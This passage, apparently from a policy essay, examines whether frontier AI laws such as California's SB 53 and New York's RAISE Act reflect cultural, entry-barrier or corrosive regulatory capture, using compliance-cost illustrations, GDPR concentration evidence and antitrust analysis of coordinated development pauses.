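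One interviewee told Wei and colleagues that politicians wanted to be close to "the cool tech CEO". Another said that executives who opposed regulation dismissed outside experts as out of date and promoted "builders", who supposedly understood AI too well to fear it. But people outside the AI companies can have high status too. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known academic researchers in the field, signed an open letter in 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

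A company's standing does not guarantee it favorable treatment from government. In 2026 the US Department of Defense designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company went to court. According to LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, a federal judge granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction on 26 March. A dispute with a single department is weak evidence about Congress or the states, but it counts against the idea that officials generally defer to leading developers.

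### Who framed the problem

Interviewees mentioned agenda-setting more than any other mechanism, and it could have influenced frontier AI law before drafting began. SB 53 treats catastrophic risk as the problem and disclosure as the main remedy. A legislator who had started with lost jobs, discrimination, surveillance or the market power of a few firms would have written a different law.

Critics of the industry argue that companies helped narrow the range of AI risks that policymakers consider. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper arguing that policymakers overlook addiction and the loss of human skills, links current safety priorities to company initiatives and technical AI research. It also recognises that think tanks, non-profits and academics compete to influence the agenda. An expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues complained that attention to generated text and images left police and military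 uses of AI unexamined.

Concern about catastrophe did not begin in the companies, however. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about the dangers of advanced AI, the year before OpenAI was founded in 2015. Advocacy groups sponsored SB 53, and free-market critics blame those groups for the focus on catastrophe. The R Street Institute, a think tank, argues that campaigners can legitimise some ways of seeing a new problem and push others aside, and that industry lobbyists then bend the resulting rules to their own advantage. This is Yandle's story of the Baptists and the bootleggers, with the campaigners as the Baptists who set the agenda.

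The case that developers influenced the remedy is stronger. Some interviewees feared that voluntary policies such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy were setting the agenda for regulation, and SB 53 did make safety frameworks compulsory. But the idea came partly from outside the companies, since Anthropic credited the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose evaluation team later became METR, with originating the approach. Outsiders had also asked for a pause, which no developer adopted and no legislature enacted. Companies may have influenced the law mainly by choosing among outsiders' ideas, because legislators find it easier to require something a company has already tried. That is a sensible reason to prefer a proposal, but it gives developers some control over which proposals look practical.

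Companies present privacy tools, measures against bias, model evaluations and alignment techniques (methods of making a model behave as intended) as answers to public concerns. Yew and Judge (2025) argued in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that these technologies also serve as "mechanisms of legal influence". For example, a company that trains a model without moving users' data off their phones might argue that rules written for central databases do not apply to it. A developer with its own safety tests can tell legislators that official tests are unnecessary.

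A technique that serves a company's legal interests can still protect people. SB 53 is open to Yew and Judge's criticism because it makes each developer's own framework the standard. It also undercuts part of that criticism, because the state can penalise a company for breaking the framework it has published.

### Arguments against regulation

In news coverage, companies mostly argue for less regulation. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) coded 100 news articles using their own list of 27 mechanisms of capture. They took 25 from a collection of stories about capture that researchers had assembled. The other 75 were Reuters reports from periods around three international AI summits and the negotiations over the EU's AI Act.

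The coders found 249 instances of the capture mechanisms, with at least one in all but 11 articles. They also recorded the arguments used to justify industry's conduct, which appeared in 49 articles and fell into 11 groups. The most common were that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) and that rules are needless red tape (15), followed by appeals to the national interest and to competitiveness. None of the 11 groups concerned catastrophic risk, which is some evidence that the industry does not usually influence the debate by appealing to fear of catastrophe. But the coders were looking for arguments that excused capture, so they would have been less likely to record a company's call for safety legislation.

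The total of 249 is a poor guide to how much capture exists, for several reasons:

- Article selection made a large difference. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the hand-picked articles but only 3 percent of the Reuters ones, and the revolving door in 24 percent and 5 percent.
- Two people coded each article separately, and at first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100. For 35 they had none in common. They settled the differences through discussion.
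- The categories are wide. Many instances involve companies ignoring or misreading copyright, privacy or competition law, which may be serious misconduct without being an attempt to change the rules.
- One category covers governments that adopt the industry's framing. An article can show that an official repeated a company's argument, but not whether the official learned it from the company, already believed it or thought it would please voters.

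Birhane and colleagues said they did not set out to measure the extent of capture or establish its causes, but they urged policymakers to treat it as an emergency. Their coding does not support going that far. Their study is more useful as a catalogue of what companies publicly do and argue.

The appeal to national interest has also drawn criticism. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes a "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country will be safer if it removes safeguards to win an AI race. This framing favours developers more directly than the catastrophic-risk framing, since it is an argument for governments to do less.

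### The Senate's hearings

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach identified three assumptions that industry witnesses promoted and senators took up: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies embody American values in a contest with China.

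Some of the transcripts support this account. At the first hearing, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke of one day curing cancer but said current systems could not do so. At the second, the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that caution. He also dismissed the idea of a pause, saying, "I don't think it's going to happen."

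Other evidence is weaker than it looks. Leach paired an Nvidia executive's remark that the AI genie was already out of the bottle with Senator Cory Booker's use of the same image. But Booker spoke at the first hearing and the executive at the third, so Booker cannot have picked up the phrase from that testimony. The largest claim about benefits, that AI would be worth at least $14 quadrillion, came from Russell, an academic who had signed the letter calling for a pause.

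Leach also described the witnesses as overwhelmingly from the technology industry. The paper's appendix lists 21 people, nine of whom worked for technology companies at the time. Several others had industry connections, but these included former employees who had come to criticise their old companies, and Leach classed Bengio as partly industry. The hearings show that senators and companies shared assumptions, but a researcher would also need to know what the senators believed beforehand to show that they got those assumptions from the companies.

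### Can anything count against it?

The most serious objection to cultural capture is that it can explain any outcome. A proponent can read an official's agreement with a company as capture, disagreement as incomplete capture, and an appeal to evidence as unconscious influence. Kwak acknowledged much of this difficulty, writing in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture* (2013) that the hard part had been telling cultural capture from "plain old ideology". In *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), he conceded that regulatory decisions always have more causes than are needed to explain them, and that data on officials' social ties are scarce.

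He still thought the idea worth keeping, because a government that guards only against bribery leaves every other kind of influence unchecked. That is a good reason to take precautions, but it does not help show that a particular law resulted from cultural capture. The same charge can also be made about any group's influence. Critics of the US Environmental Protection Agency have said that environmental groups captured it, and an official who spends time with AI safety researchers may come to share their views.

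Disagreement among companies is another problem for the theory, because officials cannot absorb an industry view that companies don't share. IBM urged the Senate to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, while several trade associations opposed it. According to the AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*, the US government had accepted the lead of "industry-centered expertise", yet large parts of the industry then fought SB 1047. Competing firms may still share deeper assumptions, such as that nobody can stop AI development, so an accusation of cultural capture should name the belief and the companies that benefit from it.

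### Tests that could fail

To distinguish cultural capture from honest persuasion, researchers can check whether officials' views change with a company's interests while the public evidence stays the same. Suppose a developer stopped supporting compulsory audits, and a researcher compared 20 legislative staff in regular contact with the company to 20 without such contact. If nine of the first group (45 percent) and three of the second (15 percent) changed their minds, the 30-point gap would suggest that the company had some influence beyond that of the public evidence. The gap might still reflect private evidence, so the researcher would also have to ask what the company had told the staff.

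Altman's testimony offers a rough test of cultural capture. In May 2023 he suggested to Blumenthal's subcommittee that the government should license the most capable models. That September, Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, its senior Republican, proposed a licensing system. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. Blumenthal and Hawley did not follow him, and in September 2025 they introduced a bill requiring developers to put advanced models through a federal evaluation programme before deployment. Their conduct is the opposite of what cultural capture by OpenAI would predict, but two senators are a tiny sample, and both were already known as critics of technology companies.

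In a second test, researchers could give legislative staff the same memo on reporting deadlines, attributed at random to a developer, a university or an advocacy group. If staff found the developer's version more convincing, the attribution must have made the difference. Some of that extra trust might be reasonable on a technical question, so the memo should also cover a non-technical matter such as the size of penalties. Kwak doubted that such experiments would be practical for regulatory policy, but state legislators have answered detailed surveys about their work, including the one Hertel-Fernandez used.

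Researchers could also look at how officials treat dissent from someone of equal standing. In 2005 the economist Raghuram Rajan told the Federal Reserve's main policy conference that financial liberalisation was making the system less stable. Senior figures criticised him strongly and the Fed did not change its policy, although his credentials matched those of his opponents. Officials who simply deferred to prestige should at least have hesitated, so the episode suggests that group loyalty or conviction mattered more. For AI, researchers could record how often officials commissioned further work after a respected outsider contradicted a developer.

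The evidence on SB 53 allows a limited test of cultural capture. If it were the main influence, legislators would probably have deferred to developers most on obscure technical questions. But the late changes on penalties and whistleblowers were not especially technical, and ordinary lobbying explains them well enough. Cultural capture may still explain the earlier choice of disclosure as the remedy, which needed no pressure because most of those involved already agreed on it.

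## Do transparency laws protect incumbents from competitors?

Anthropic's critics say it supports SB 53 for commercial reasons. A firm can profit from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its competitors more. Entry-barrier capture occurs when an industry obtains such rules and its established firms (incumbents) face less competition as a result.

Applied to frontier AI law, the argument has four premises:

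1. Compliance costs money that developers would not otherwise spend.
2. The cost weighs more on rivals than on the companies that proposed the rules.
3. The law covers those rivals.
4. The difference in cost is large enough to change which firms enter the market or stay in it.

The argument fails if any of its four premises is false. If all four are true, the law protects incumbents, but it meets Carpenter and Moss's test for capture only if the public loses more from weaker competition than it gains in safety and the incumbents acted to bring this about.

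### Raising rivals' costs

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), by the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman, contrasts raising a competitor's costs with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells below cost until a competitor gives up. Predatory pricing loses money at first and pays off only if the competitor leaves. Raising a rival's costs can be profitable immediately, even if the rival stays in the market, because a rival with higher costs tends to produce less and charge more, which lets the first firm raise its own price. The first firm also doesn't need large reserves.

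Suppose an incumbent sells q units, and a new rule raises the market price by Δp and the incumbent's own cost per unit by Δc. If its sales hardly change, its profit changes by about

q × (Δp − Δc)

If a rule raises rivals' costs by $1 a unit and the price rises by the same amount, an incumbent whose own costs rise by only 30 cents makes an extra 70 cents a unit. On sales of a million units, that is $700,000, so the rule would be worth lobbying for even though the incumbent has to comply too.

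Disclosure duties are less useful for this purpose because most of their cost is fixed. A safety framework costs about the same to write whether a model has a thousand users or a hundred million. A fixed cost doesn't make serving another customer more expensive, so a rival that stays in business has little reason to raise its price. The incumbent benefits only if the cost drives a firm out or deters one from entering, so the case against transparency laws depends heavily on the fourth premise.

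### One cost, three firms

Suppose, purely for illustration, that compliance costs every covered firm $5 million a year.

| Firm's yearly revenue | Cost as a share of revenue, no exemption | Cost with firms up to $500 million exempt |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| $500 million | 1% | 0% |
| $50 million | 10% | 0% |

Without an exemption, compliance would cost the smallest firm 200 times as large a share of its revenue as it would cost the largest. If the smallest firm had a 10 percent profit margin, compliance would consume its entire profit. An exemption like SB 53's spares both the smallest and the middle firm, because the law's heavier duties begin above $500 million in annual revenue.

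Transparency laws put firms just above the revenue threshold at a disadvantage. A firm with revenue of $501 million would pay about 1 percent of its revenue for compliance, 20 times the largest firm's share. Such firms may be the most likely to challenge the leaders, so an incumbent seeking protection would want the law to cover them. But a cost of 1 percent would rarely determine whether a company of that size stays in the market.

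Anthropic's July 2025 proposal would have covered more challengers than the enacted law does. A $5 million cost would equal 5 percent of revenue for a company at the proposal's threshold of about $100 million, and an alternative spending test would have covered some companies with even less revenue. Critics can reasonably cite this as evidence that Anthropic wanted to burden competitors. But the governor's working group had warned that small companies can build powerful models, so a developer worried about safety would also want a low threshold. Anthropic would have been about equally likely to make this proposal with either motive.

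SB 53 also applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which exempts most start-ups. *SB 53 FAQs*, written about an earlier version of the bill, put the cost of a training run that size in the high tens of millions of dollars and named OpenAI and xAI as the only companies publicly known to have done one. This protection will weaken over time. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) notes that 10²⁶ operations cost roughly $100 million when policy researchers proposed the threshold in 2023, and that better chips steadily reduce the cost. If the cost halved every two years, it would reach $25 million by 2027.

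SB 53's revenue exemption is only partial, because a small firm that crosses the computing threshold still has some disclosure and reporting duties. The EU's AI Act protects small developers less, since its computing threshold is ten times lower and applies regardless of revenue. The third premise is therefore more plausible in Europe than in California. Both kinds of threshold also depend on agreed methods of counting, which *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) covers.

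### What compliance is likely to cost

Few estimates exist of how long it takes to comply with the frontier laws, and most come from people who already had a view of the laws. In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025), Will Rinehart, a senior fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, used several leading language models to estimate, from the bill's text, how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply with New York's RAISE Act. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year.

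At an assumed $200 an hour, the first year would cost between $214,000 and $562,000. The higher figure is about 0.1 percent of revenue for a firm with $500 million, about 0.6 percent of the cost of a $100 million training run, and about a ninth of the $5 million in the illustration above. Even if the true cost were several times higher, it would be unlikely to keep a serious competitor out.

This is weak evidence, however. Language models have no records of what compliance costs, and Rinehart took their wide disagreement as a sign that the burden was uncertain. Staff hours also leave out auditors' fees, legal risk and any delay to a release. But the bill he tested in June 2025 required regular outside audits, which SB 53 does not, so California's law should take fewer hours. An earlier exercise of the same kind, *How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S.?*, had ChatGPT, Claude and Grok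 play compliance officers facing new Californian privacy provisions and a federal reporting rule, and they predicted much higher costs than the official estimates.

Critics of AI regulation often cite larger figures for the EU's AI Act. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) repeats estimates of up to €400,000 to bring some systems into compliance and up to 17 percent in extra development costs. These figures concern particular AI systems and models under a much broader law, so they do not measure the cost of publishing a safety framework. The American average that O'Keefe and Frazier cite, 1.34 percent of a firm's labour costs, does not measure it either, because it covers all the regulation that firms face.

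Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of other companies have voluntarily agreed to follow the EU's Code of Practice. Gounardes and Bores (2025), the sponsors of New York's RAISE Act, argue in *Europe's New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary* that this disproves claims that such safeguards are bad for business or impossible to follow. The signatures show that these companies could bear the duties, but firms that found them too expensive would have been less likely to sign.

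If developers already do most of what a law requires, the first premise is weak for them, but the second becomes stronger. A company that has written a framework and publishes system cards pays little extra to comply, while a newcomer must start from nothing. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes more disclosure about models that companies use internally. It suggests that, after the initial setup, each report should take comparatively little work for developers that already produce model cards, test results and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe). It leaves estimates of the time and staff required to future research.

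Differences between state laws also add to the cost of compliance. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), New York requires developers to register with the state and to report safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. New York also lets regulators write detailed rules and allows penalties of $3 million for repeated violations. The final New York law does copy California's exemption for developers with lower revenue. According to the National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), legislators agreed to replace a threshold based on training costs with one of $500 million in revenue, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

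Cheaper compliance would reduce large companies' advantage over small ones. O'Keefe and Frazier expect AI systems to take over much of the work, including testing models, monitoring for incidents and filing reports. They propose "automatability triggers", which would delay a rule until AI could meet most of its demands at a set cost, so that start-ups would not have to hire large compliance teams. They describe themselves as generally on opposite sides of the debate over regulating AI, which makes their joint proposal more interesting than one from either side alone. The delay would be risky if a danger emerged before the trigger was met.

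### Evidence from Europe's privacy law

Nobody can yet measure how the frontier laws have affected competition, so researchers and critics look to older technology rules. The best-known case is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which limits how firms collect and share personal data and became enforceable on 25 May 2018. *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022), an often-cited study, examined the GDPR's effect on "web technology vendors", the companies that supply websites with advertising, hosting and visitor statistics.

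Researchers repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites in Europe, North America and elsewhere during 2018, using a connection that made them look like visitors from France, and recorded which vendors each site's pages contacted. One week after enforcement of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began, the average site used 12.4 vendors, down from 14.5, a fall of about 15 percent. Three quarters of the fall came within days of the deadline, which makes the law a much more likely cause than a gradual change in technology.

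The websites mostly dropped smaller vendors. Johnson and colleagues measured market concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of firms' percentage market shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. The index rose from 146 to 171 (17 percent) for all vendors and from 348 to 436 (25 percent) for advertising vendors. Among sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a rival and then dropped one, 98.9 percent kept Google. Google and Facebook accounted for the whole increase in concentration, which fell by about 6 percent among the remaining vendors.

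By the end of 2018, the number of vendors and the overall concentration index were back where they had started, though advertising was still 6.3 percent more concentrated. Johnson and colleagues put more weight on the first week's figures because they had no clean comparison group of websites unaffected by the law, and the use of vendors had been growing anyway. Regulators issued no fines to this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have gone back to old habits once they saw that nobody was enforcing the law. The effect might have lasted under strict enforcement.

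O'Keefe and Frazier cite a working paper estimating that the GDPR led about a third of the apps on Google's app store to exit. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026) uses such studies to argue that laws written for particular technologies tend to entrench incumbents, and proposes relying on general principles such as negligence and fraud instead. Those principles place little burden on honest newcomers in advance, but they mostly apply after somebody has been harmed, which is too late for a regime meant to prevent catastrophes.

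The GDPR differs from a frontier transparency law in several respects that matter to the entrenchment argument:

| | GDPR | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Almost any firm that handles EU residents' personal data, large or small | Frontier developers, with the main duties on those above $500 million in revenue |
| Effect on the product | Restricts data that vendors need in order to work | Requires disclosure, and leaves the model alone |
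| Largest penalty | 4% of global revenue, or $400 million for a $10 billion firm | $1 million per violation |
| Customers' own liability | Websites can face fines for their use of vendors | None |

The GDPR evidence therefore supports the claim that regulation can favour large firms, but not that SB 53 does so to a similar degree. The GDPR covered the small vendors that lost business, restricted their main input and made their customers nervous, whereas SB 53 does none of these things to small developers.

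Transparency laws could still favour incumbents by influencing which suppliers customers choose. Websites favoured well-known vendors partly because they might offer better compliance and less legal risk, and a bank or hospital choosing an AI supplier may reason the same way. If such customers came to expect a published safety framework and a record of reporting to the state, an exempt developer would seem riskier, and the exemption would not help it. A small developer could publish a framework voluntarily, at some cost. Researchers could look for this effect by comparing the suppliers that large customers chose before and after January 2026.

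### The accusation against Anthropic

The best-known version of the charge came from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser. On 14 October 2025, he replied to a post on X by Anthropic's Jack Clark, writing that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* that Sacks also held the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem".

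The claim that Anthropic was "principally responsible" is the easier one to check, and the record does not support it. Senator Wiener had carried a stricter bill in 2024, advocacy groups sponsored SB 53, and Anthropic endorsed it only after the last major amendments. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 (Tech Brew, 2025), before Anthropic published its own transparency proposal. The company's safety policies and private advice influenced the debate, but no one has shown that it had the main role.

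The third premise is a problem for the claim about start-ups. Clark called the attack perplexing and answered that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could benefit "the entire ecosystem". According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, he compared disclosure to the labels on food and medicine, and said Anthropic had backed a state law only because Congress had not acted. He is right about small firms, because SB 53 spares them nearly all of its cost. He does not address the burden on challengers just above the threshold, or the advantage a company gets when a law copies its existing practice. But going by the cost estimates above, neither is likely to be worth much to a company of Anthropic's size.

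A coalition letter to New York's legislators, published as the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, argued that rules on large developers would also slow the start-ups that build products on their models. This may be true of a law that delays releases, but the harm would fall on the large developers' customers and would not protect those developers from their rivals. It is an objection to the burden of regulation, which is a different complaint from Sacks's.

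Developers of open-weight models have a more specific worry about duties to control a model after release, because they cannot recall a published model or monitor its use. SB 1047 required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, which would have been much harder for them than for a company that keeps its model on its own servers. Rinehart also noted that New York's original bill extended to some models built on top of covered ones. SB 53 contains no shutdown duty, and an open-weight developer can publish a framework as easily as any other developer. The objection would regain much of its force if the next law again required developers to control models after release.

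The charge that transparency laws protect incumbents is common in American commentary on AI. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon*, a 2026 opinion article, said that tighter regulation would probably entrench Anthropic and undermine its competitors. From the left, Noah's *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (2026) rejected President Trump's view that no regulation was needed, but warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. In December 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered that critics were misapplying the concept of regulatory capture.

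Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture supports Amodei against anyone who treats a company's request for regulation, or its benefit from the result, as proof of capture. But it also clearly covers a company that obtains costly rules in order to hold back competitors. Whether Anthropic has done so depends on the text of each rule it supports. The charge is weak for SB 53 because the law affects small rivals so little.

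### Large firms and investors on both sides

If transparency laws protected incumbents, the largest technology companies should want them, but Bloomberg found that Anthropic was the only major AI company to support SB 53 publicly. OpenAI said after the bill had passed that it could "live with it". *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reports that Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Meta concentrated their New York lobbying on bills like the RAISE Act. Spending alone does not show what a company asked for, but the trade associations that represent large technology firms opposed SB 53. The risk-based duties the associations asked for could also have brought smaller firms under the whole law.

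Venture capital firms also lobbied against the RAISE Act. A political fund called Leading the Future, with more than $100 million, planned to spend millions opposing the congressional campaign of the bill's author, Alex Bores. According to AllMind's *Here's what's in the RAISE Act*, the fund's backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. OpenAI had signed the EU's code a few months earlier, so people within one company took different positions on different rules. Investors with money in start-ups have a reason to oppose the laws, but those with a stake in Anthropic would gain if the laws held back its rivals.

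This pattern counts against the idea that incumbents as a group obtained SB 53 to shut out newcomers. It does not rule out that one developer sought an advantage over its peers, since a rule modelled on Anthropic's practice would cost Google or Meta more than Anthropic. But a few million dollars a year would not handicap either company, since both are far larger than Anthropic.

### Licences, pauses and antitrust exemptions

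Anthropic's 2026 proposals go well beyond disclosure and have to be judged separately. In June the company asked for mandatory testing of advanced models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and for government power to block dangerous ones. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that people would accuse the company of trying to lock in its dominance. By August, David Sacks was calling the plan "a DMV for AI", after the state offices that license American drivers, and warning of long queues for approval and of losing ground to China, as reported in Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). The argument that followed Amodei's post was partly about motive. Amodei had written that the most accurate criticism of AI companies was that they had not yet delivered the benefits they promised.

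Requiring approval before release delays developers as well as adding to their expenses, and the delay hurts newcomers more. Suppose approval takes three months. An established developer keeps selling its current model while it waits. A newcomer with no product on sale and running costs of $10 million a month loses $30 million, six times the yearly compliance cost in the earlier illustration. Exempting small firms would also be harder to justify, because a small firm's model can be just as dangerous. All four premises are therefore plausible for a licensing system, so its supporters have to show that the danger is serious enough to justify less competition.

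Coordinated slowing comes closer still to the cartels Stigler described, in which an industry uses the state to control entry and prices. In a 2026 essay on AI systems that could design their own successors, the Anthropic Institute, which is part of the company, said Anthropic would expect to slow or pause development if other leading developers verifiably did the same. According to *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026), Amodei called for a deliberate slowdown that September in an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier", and asked the government to mediate between companies or issue a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations.

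Economists would be suspicious of such a pause even if every participant were sincere, because agreeing to stop can raise everyone's profits. Suppose three developers each have sales of $10 billion a year, and each spends $6 billion a year on new models just to keep up with the other two. If all three stop for a year, customers have nowhere better to go, so each developer keeps its sales and saves $6 billion. A developer that stopped alone would save the same amount but lose customers, so the combined gain of $18 billion depends on the agreement. A pause could also reduce profits. If better models would have brought each developer $8 billion from new customers, pausing would cost each of them a net $2 billion. A company's willingness to pause is better evidence of good faith in this second case.

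American courts usually condemn an agreement between competitors to limit output without considering the reasons for it, a rule known as "per se" illegality. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) applies this rule to a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer whose model fails a safety test stops work on it and the others pause work on similar models. Companies that each decide for themselves to pause under public pressure run little legal risk, but one company's pause achieves little. A formal agreement could be effective but would probably carry the most legal risk, because the commitments, notifications and checks that make a pause credible would also serve as proof that competitors had agreed to restrict supply.

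A safety motive might not protect the companies from antitrust liability. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition endangered the public. The Supreme Court called the argument "nothing less than a frontal assault" on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead accepts that courts might view AI differently, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall on outsiders, but doubts that a company's lawyers would want to spend years litigating the question.

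Felstead's cleanest solution is a statute requiring developers to stop when their models cross specified capability thresholds, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring. This would remove the legal problem but not the economic one, because the same companies would still be holding back the same products, and newcomers, who could ignore a private agreement, would have to obey the statute. Felstead therefore opposes any general exemption for AI companies and favours a narrow mechanism, with conditions that prevent companies from using it as cover for collusion.

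In July 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would let AI companies share information about threats, including "distillation", in which somebody trains a model on the outputs of a better one. Its sponsors say price-fixing would remain illegal. Hostile states can use distillation to copy American models, but it is also one of the cheapest ways for a smaller rival to catch up. Cooperation against it could therefore both improve security and protect incumbents.

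Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, a smaller Canadian rival, replied to Amodei's essay that the safety appeals looked like a disguised anti-competitive scheme that would let "market-dominant" labs define the industry's rules. Critics have raised similar fears about a standards body that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are reportedly planning, which could leave out open-source developers and smaller firms. Gomez and Amodei both have an interest in the matter, but the worry about who writes the standards is well founded.

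On 30 November 2026 Amodei published a second essay on pacing, which proposed five groups of regulations. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported that it was received coolly outside Anthropic. The company had not included its pacing ideas in the draft bill it gave to Congress. According to Mowshowitz, Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said in October that the ideas were so new that the company was still working out whether they could become policy language.

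The wording of any policy to pause AI development will strongly affect competition. A pause triggered by a dangerous capability would stop the leading developers first and let others catch up to the same point, reducing the incumbents' lead. A freeze on all large training runs would keep every company in its current position, which would benefit the leading companies far more.

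## Rules weakened in drafting and federal override of state law

Aidan Gomez of Cohere complained that Anthropic wanted rules heavy enough to hold back its rivals. Many safety advocates complain of the opposite, that the leading developers are getting rules too light to protect anyone. Carpenter and Moss call this corrosive capture, in which organised firms make regulation weaker than the legislation intended, or than the public interest recommends, by making its text, application or enforcement less strict or less costly for themselves.

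In corrosive capture, an industry seeks fewer duties, lower fines and slower enforcement, which harms the people the law was meant to protect. This is the reverse of entry-barrier capture, in which firms seek more duties and wider coverage that harm their smaller competitors. The remedies also conflict, because a law that shuts out rivals may need repeal, while a corroded law needs strengthening.

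Critics of Anthropic sometimes accuse it both of seeking rules that burden its challengers and of weakening safety rules. Both accusations can be true of a single law, but only if they concern different clauses. For example, a law might require expensive paperwork from every challenger while leaving the government unable to stop a dangerous model.

### How a weak law can do harm

A weak law can leave the public worse off than no law if it prevents a stronger one, either by preempting state law or by satisfying the political demand for action.

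A federal "floor" sets a minimum that states can exceed, while a "ceiling" bars them from setting stricter rules, even if the federal rule is weak.

Suppose that existing state laws on frontier AI bring the public a net benefit of $30 million a year, a weak federal law would bring $40 million, and a strong one would bring $100 million. If Congress does nothing now, there is a 50 percent chance of a strong law within a few years, and otherwise the state laws continue.

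| What Congress does now | Chance of a strong law later | Expected yearly benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | $65 million |
| Weak floor, demand for action unchanged | 50% | $70 million |
| Weak floor, demand for action falls | 20% | $52 million |
| Weak ceiling, which Congress never revisits | 0% | $40 million |

The weak ceiling is better than today's state laws but worse than waiting, so someone who compares it only with present conditions will miss the harm. In this example, even a floor does harm if it lowers the chance of a strong law below about 42 percent.

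A weak law can also raise that chance if it gives legislators evidence for later rules, as SB 53's defenders hoped it would. Whether a weak law reduces or increases demand for further rules is an empirical question, and the answer depends heavily on whether the law leaves other legislatures free to act on what they learn.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, after its drafters consulted extensively with people who work on AI safety. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that legislators would amend it. New York governors often bargain this way, because threatening a veto can get them changes that were not in the bill the legislature passed.

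| Provision | Bill passed in June 2025 | Law after the agreed amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | No release if the model creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No such ban |
| Developers with the main duties | Those that had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models | Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
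| Reporting of safety incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Oversight office | None | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

The most important change was the loss of the ban on release. The June bill would have set a standard for when a developer could release a model, whereas the final law mostly requires the developer to explain its decisions. But the amendments did not all favour industry. The state kept its short reporting deadline, and the new office can write detailed rules, which no Californian agency can do under SB 53.

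Hochul asked for the changes and had proposed replacing most of the bill with text close to California's. Large technology companies and venture capital firms had lobbied against it. Jack Clark of Anthropic said after the June vote that his company had given feedback on the bill and still had concerns. He thought that important definitions were too broad or unclear and that a developer might get no chance to correct a deficiency before the state enforced the law. He also thought that the 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents was too short and that multimillion-dollar fines threatened smaller companies. Supporters considered the point about fines misleading because the bill covered only developers that had spent more than $100 million on training.

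Legislators changed the definitions and cut the fines, as Clark would have wanted, but they kept the 72-hour deadline. Anthropic and OpenAI both welcomed the version that Hochul signed. The result partly matches what Anthropic sought, but the evidence that Anthropic caused it is weak. Other companies disliked the same provisions, and Hochul could use California's milder statute, which had already passed, as a model.

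Whether the changes count as corrosive capture also depends on what the law is compared with. It is plainly weaker than the bill that legislators passed. But California's working group concentrated on disclosure, incident reporting and outside assessment, so its advice is not evidence that dropping a ban on release was a mistake. New York had no comparable expert report of its own. A critic could still defend the ban by arguing that a company should not release a product it has good reason to think is unreasonably dangerous.

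### Illinois's SB 315

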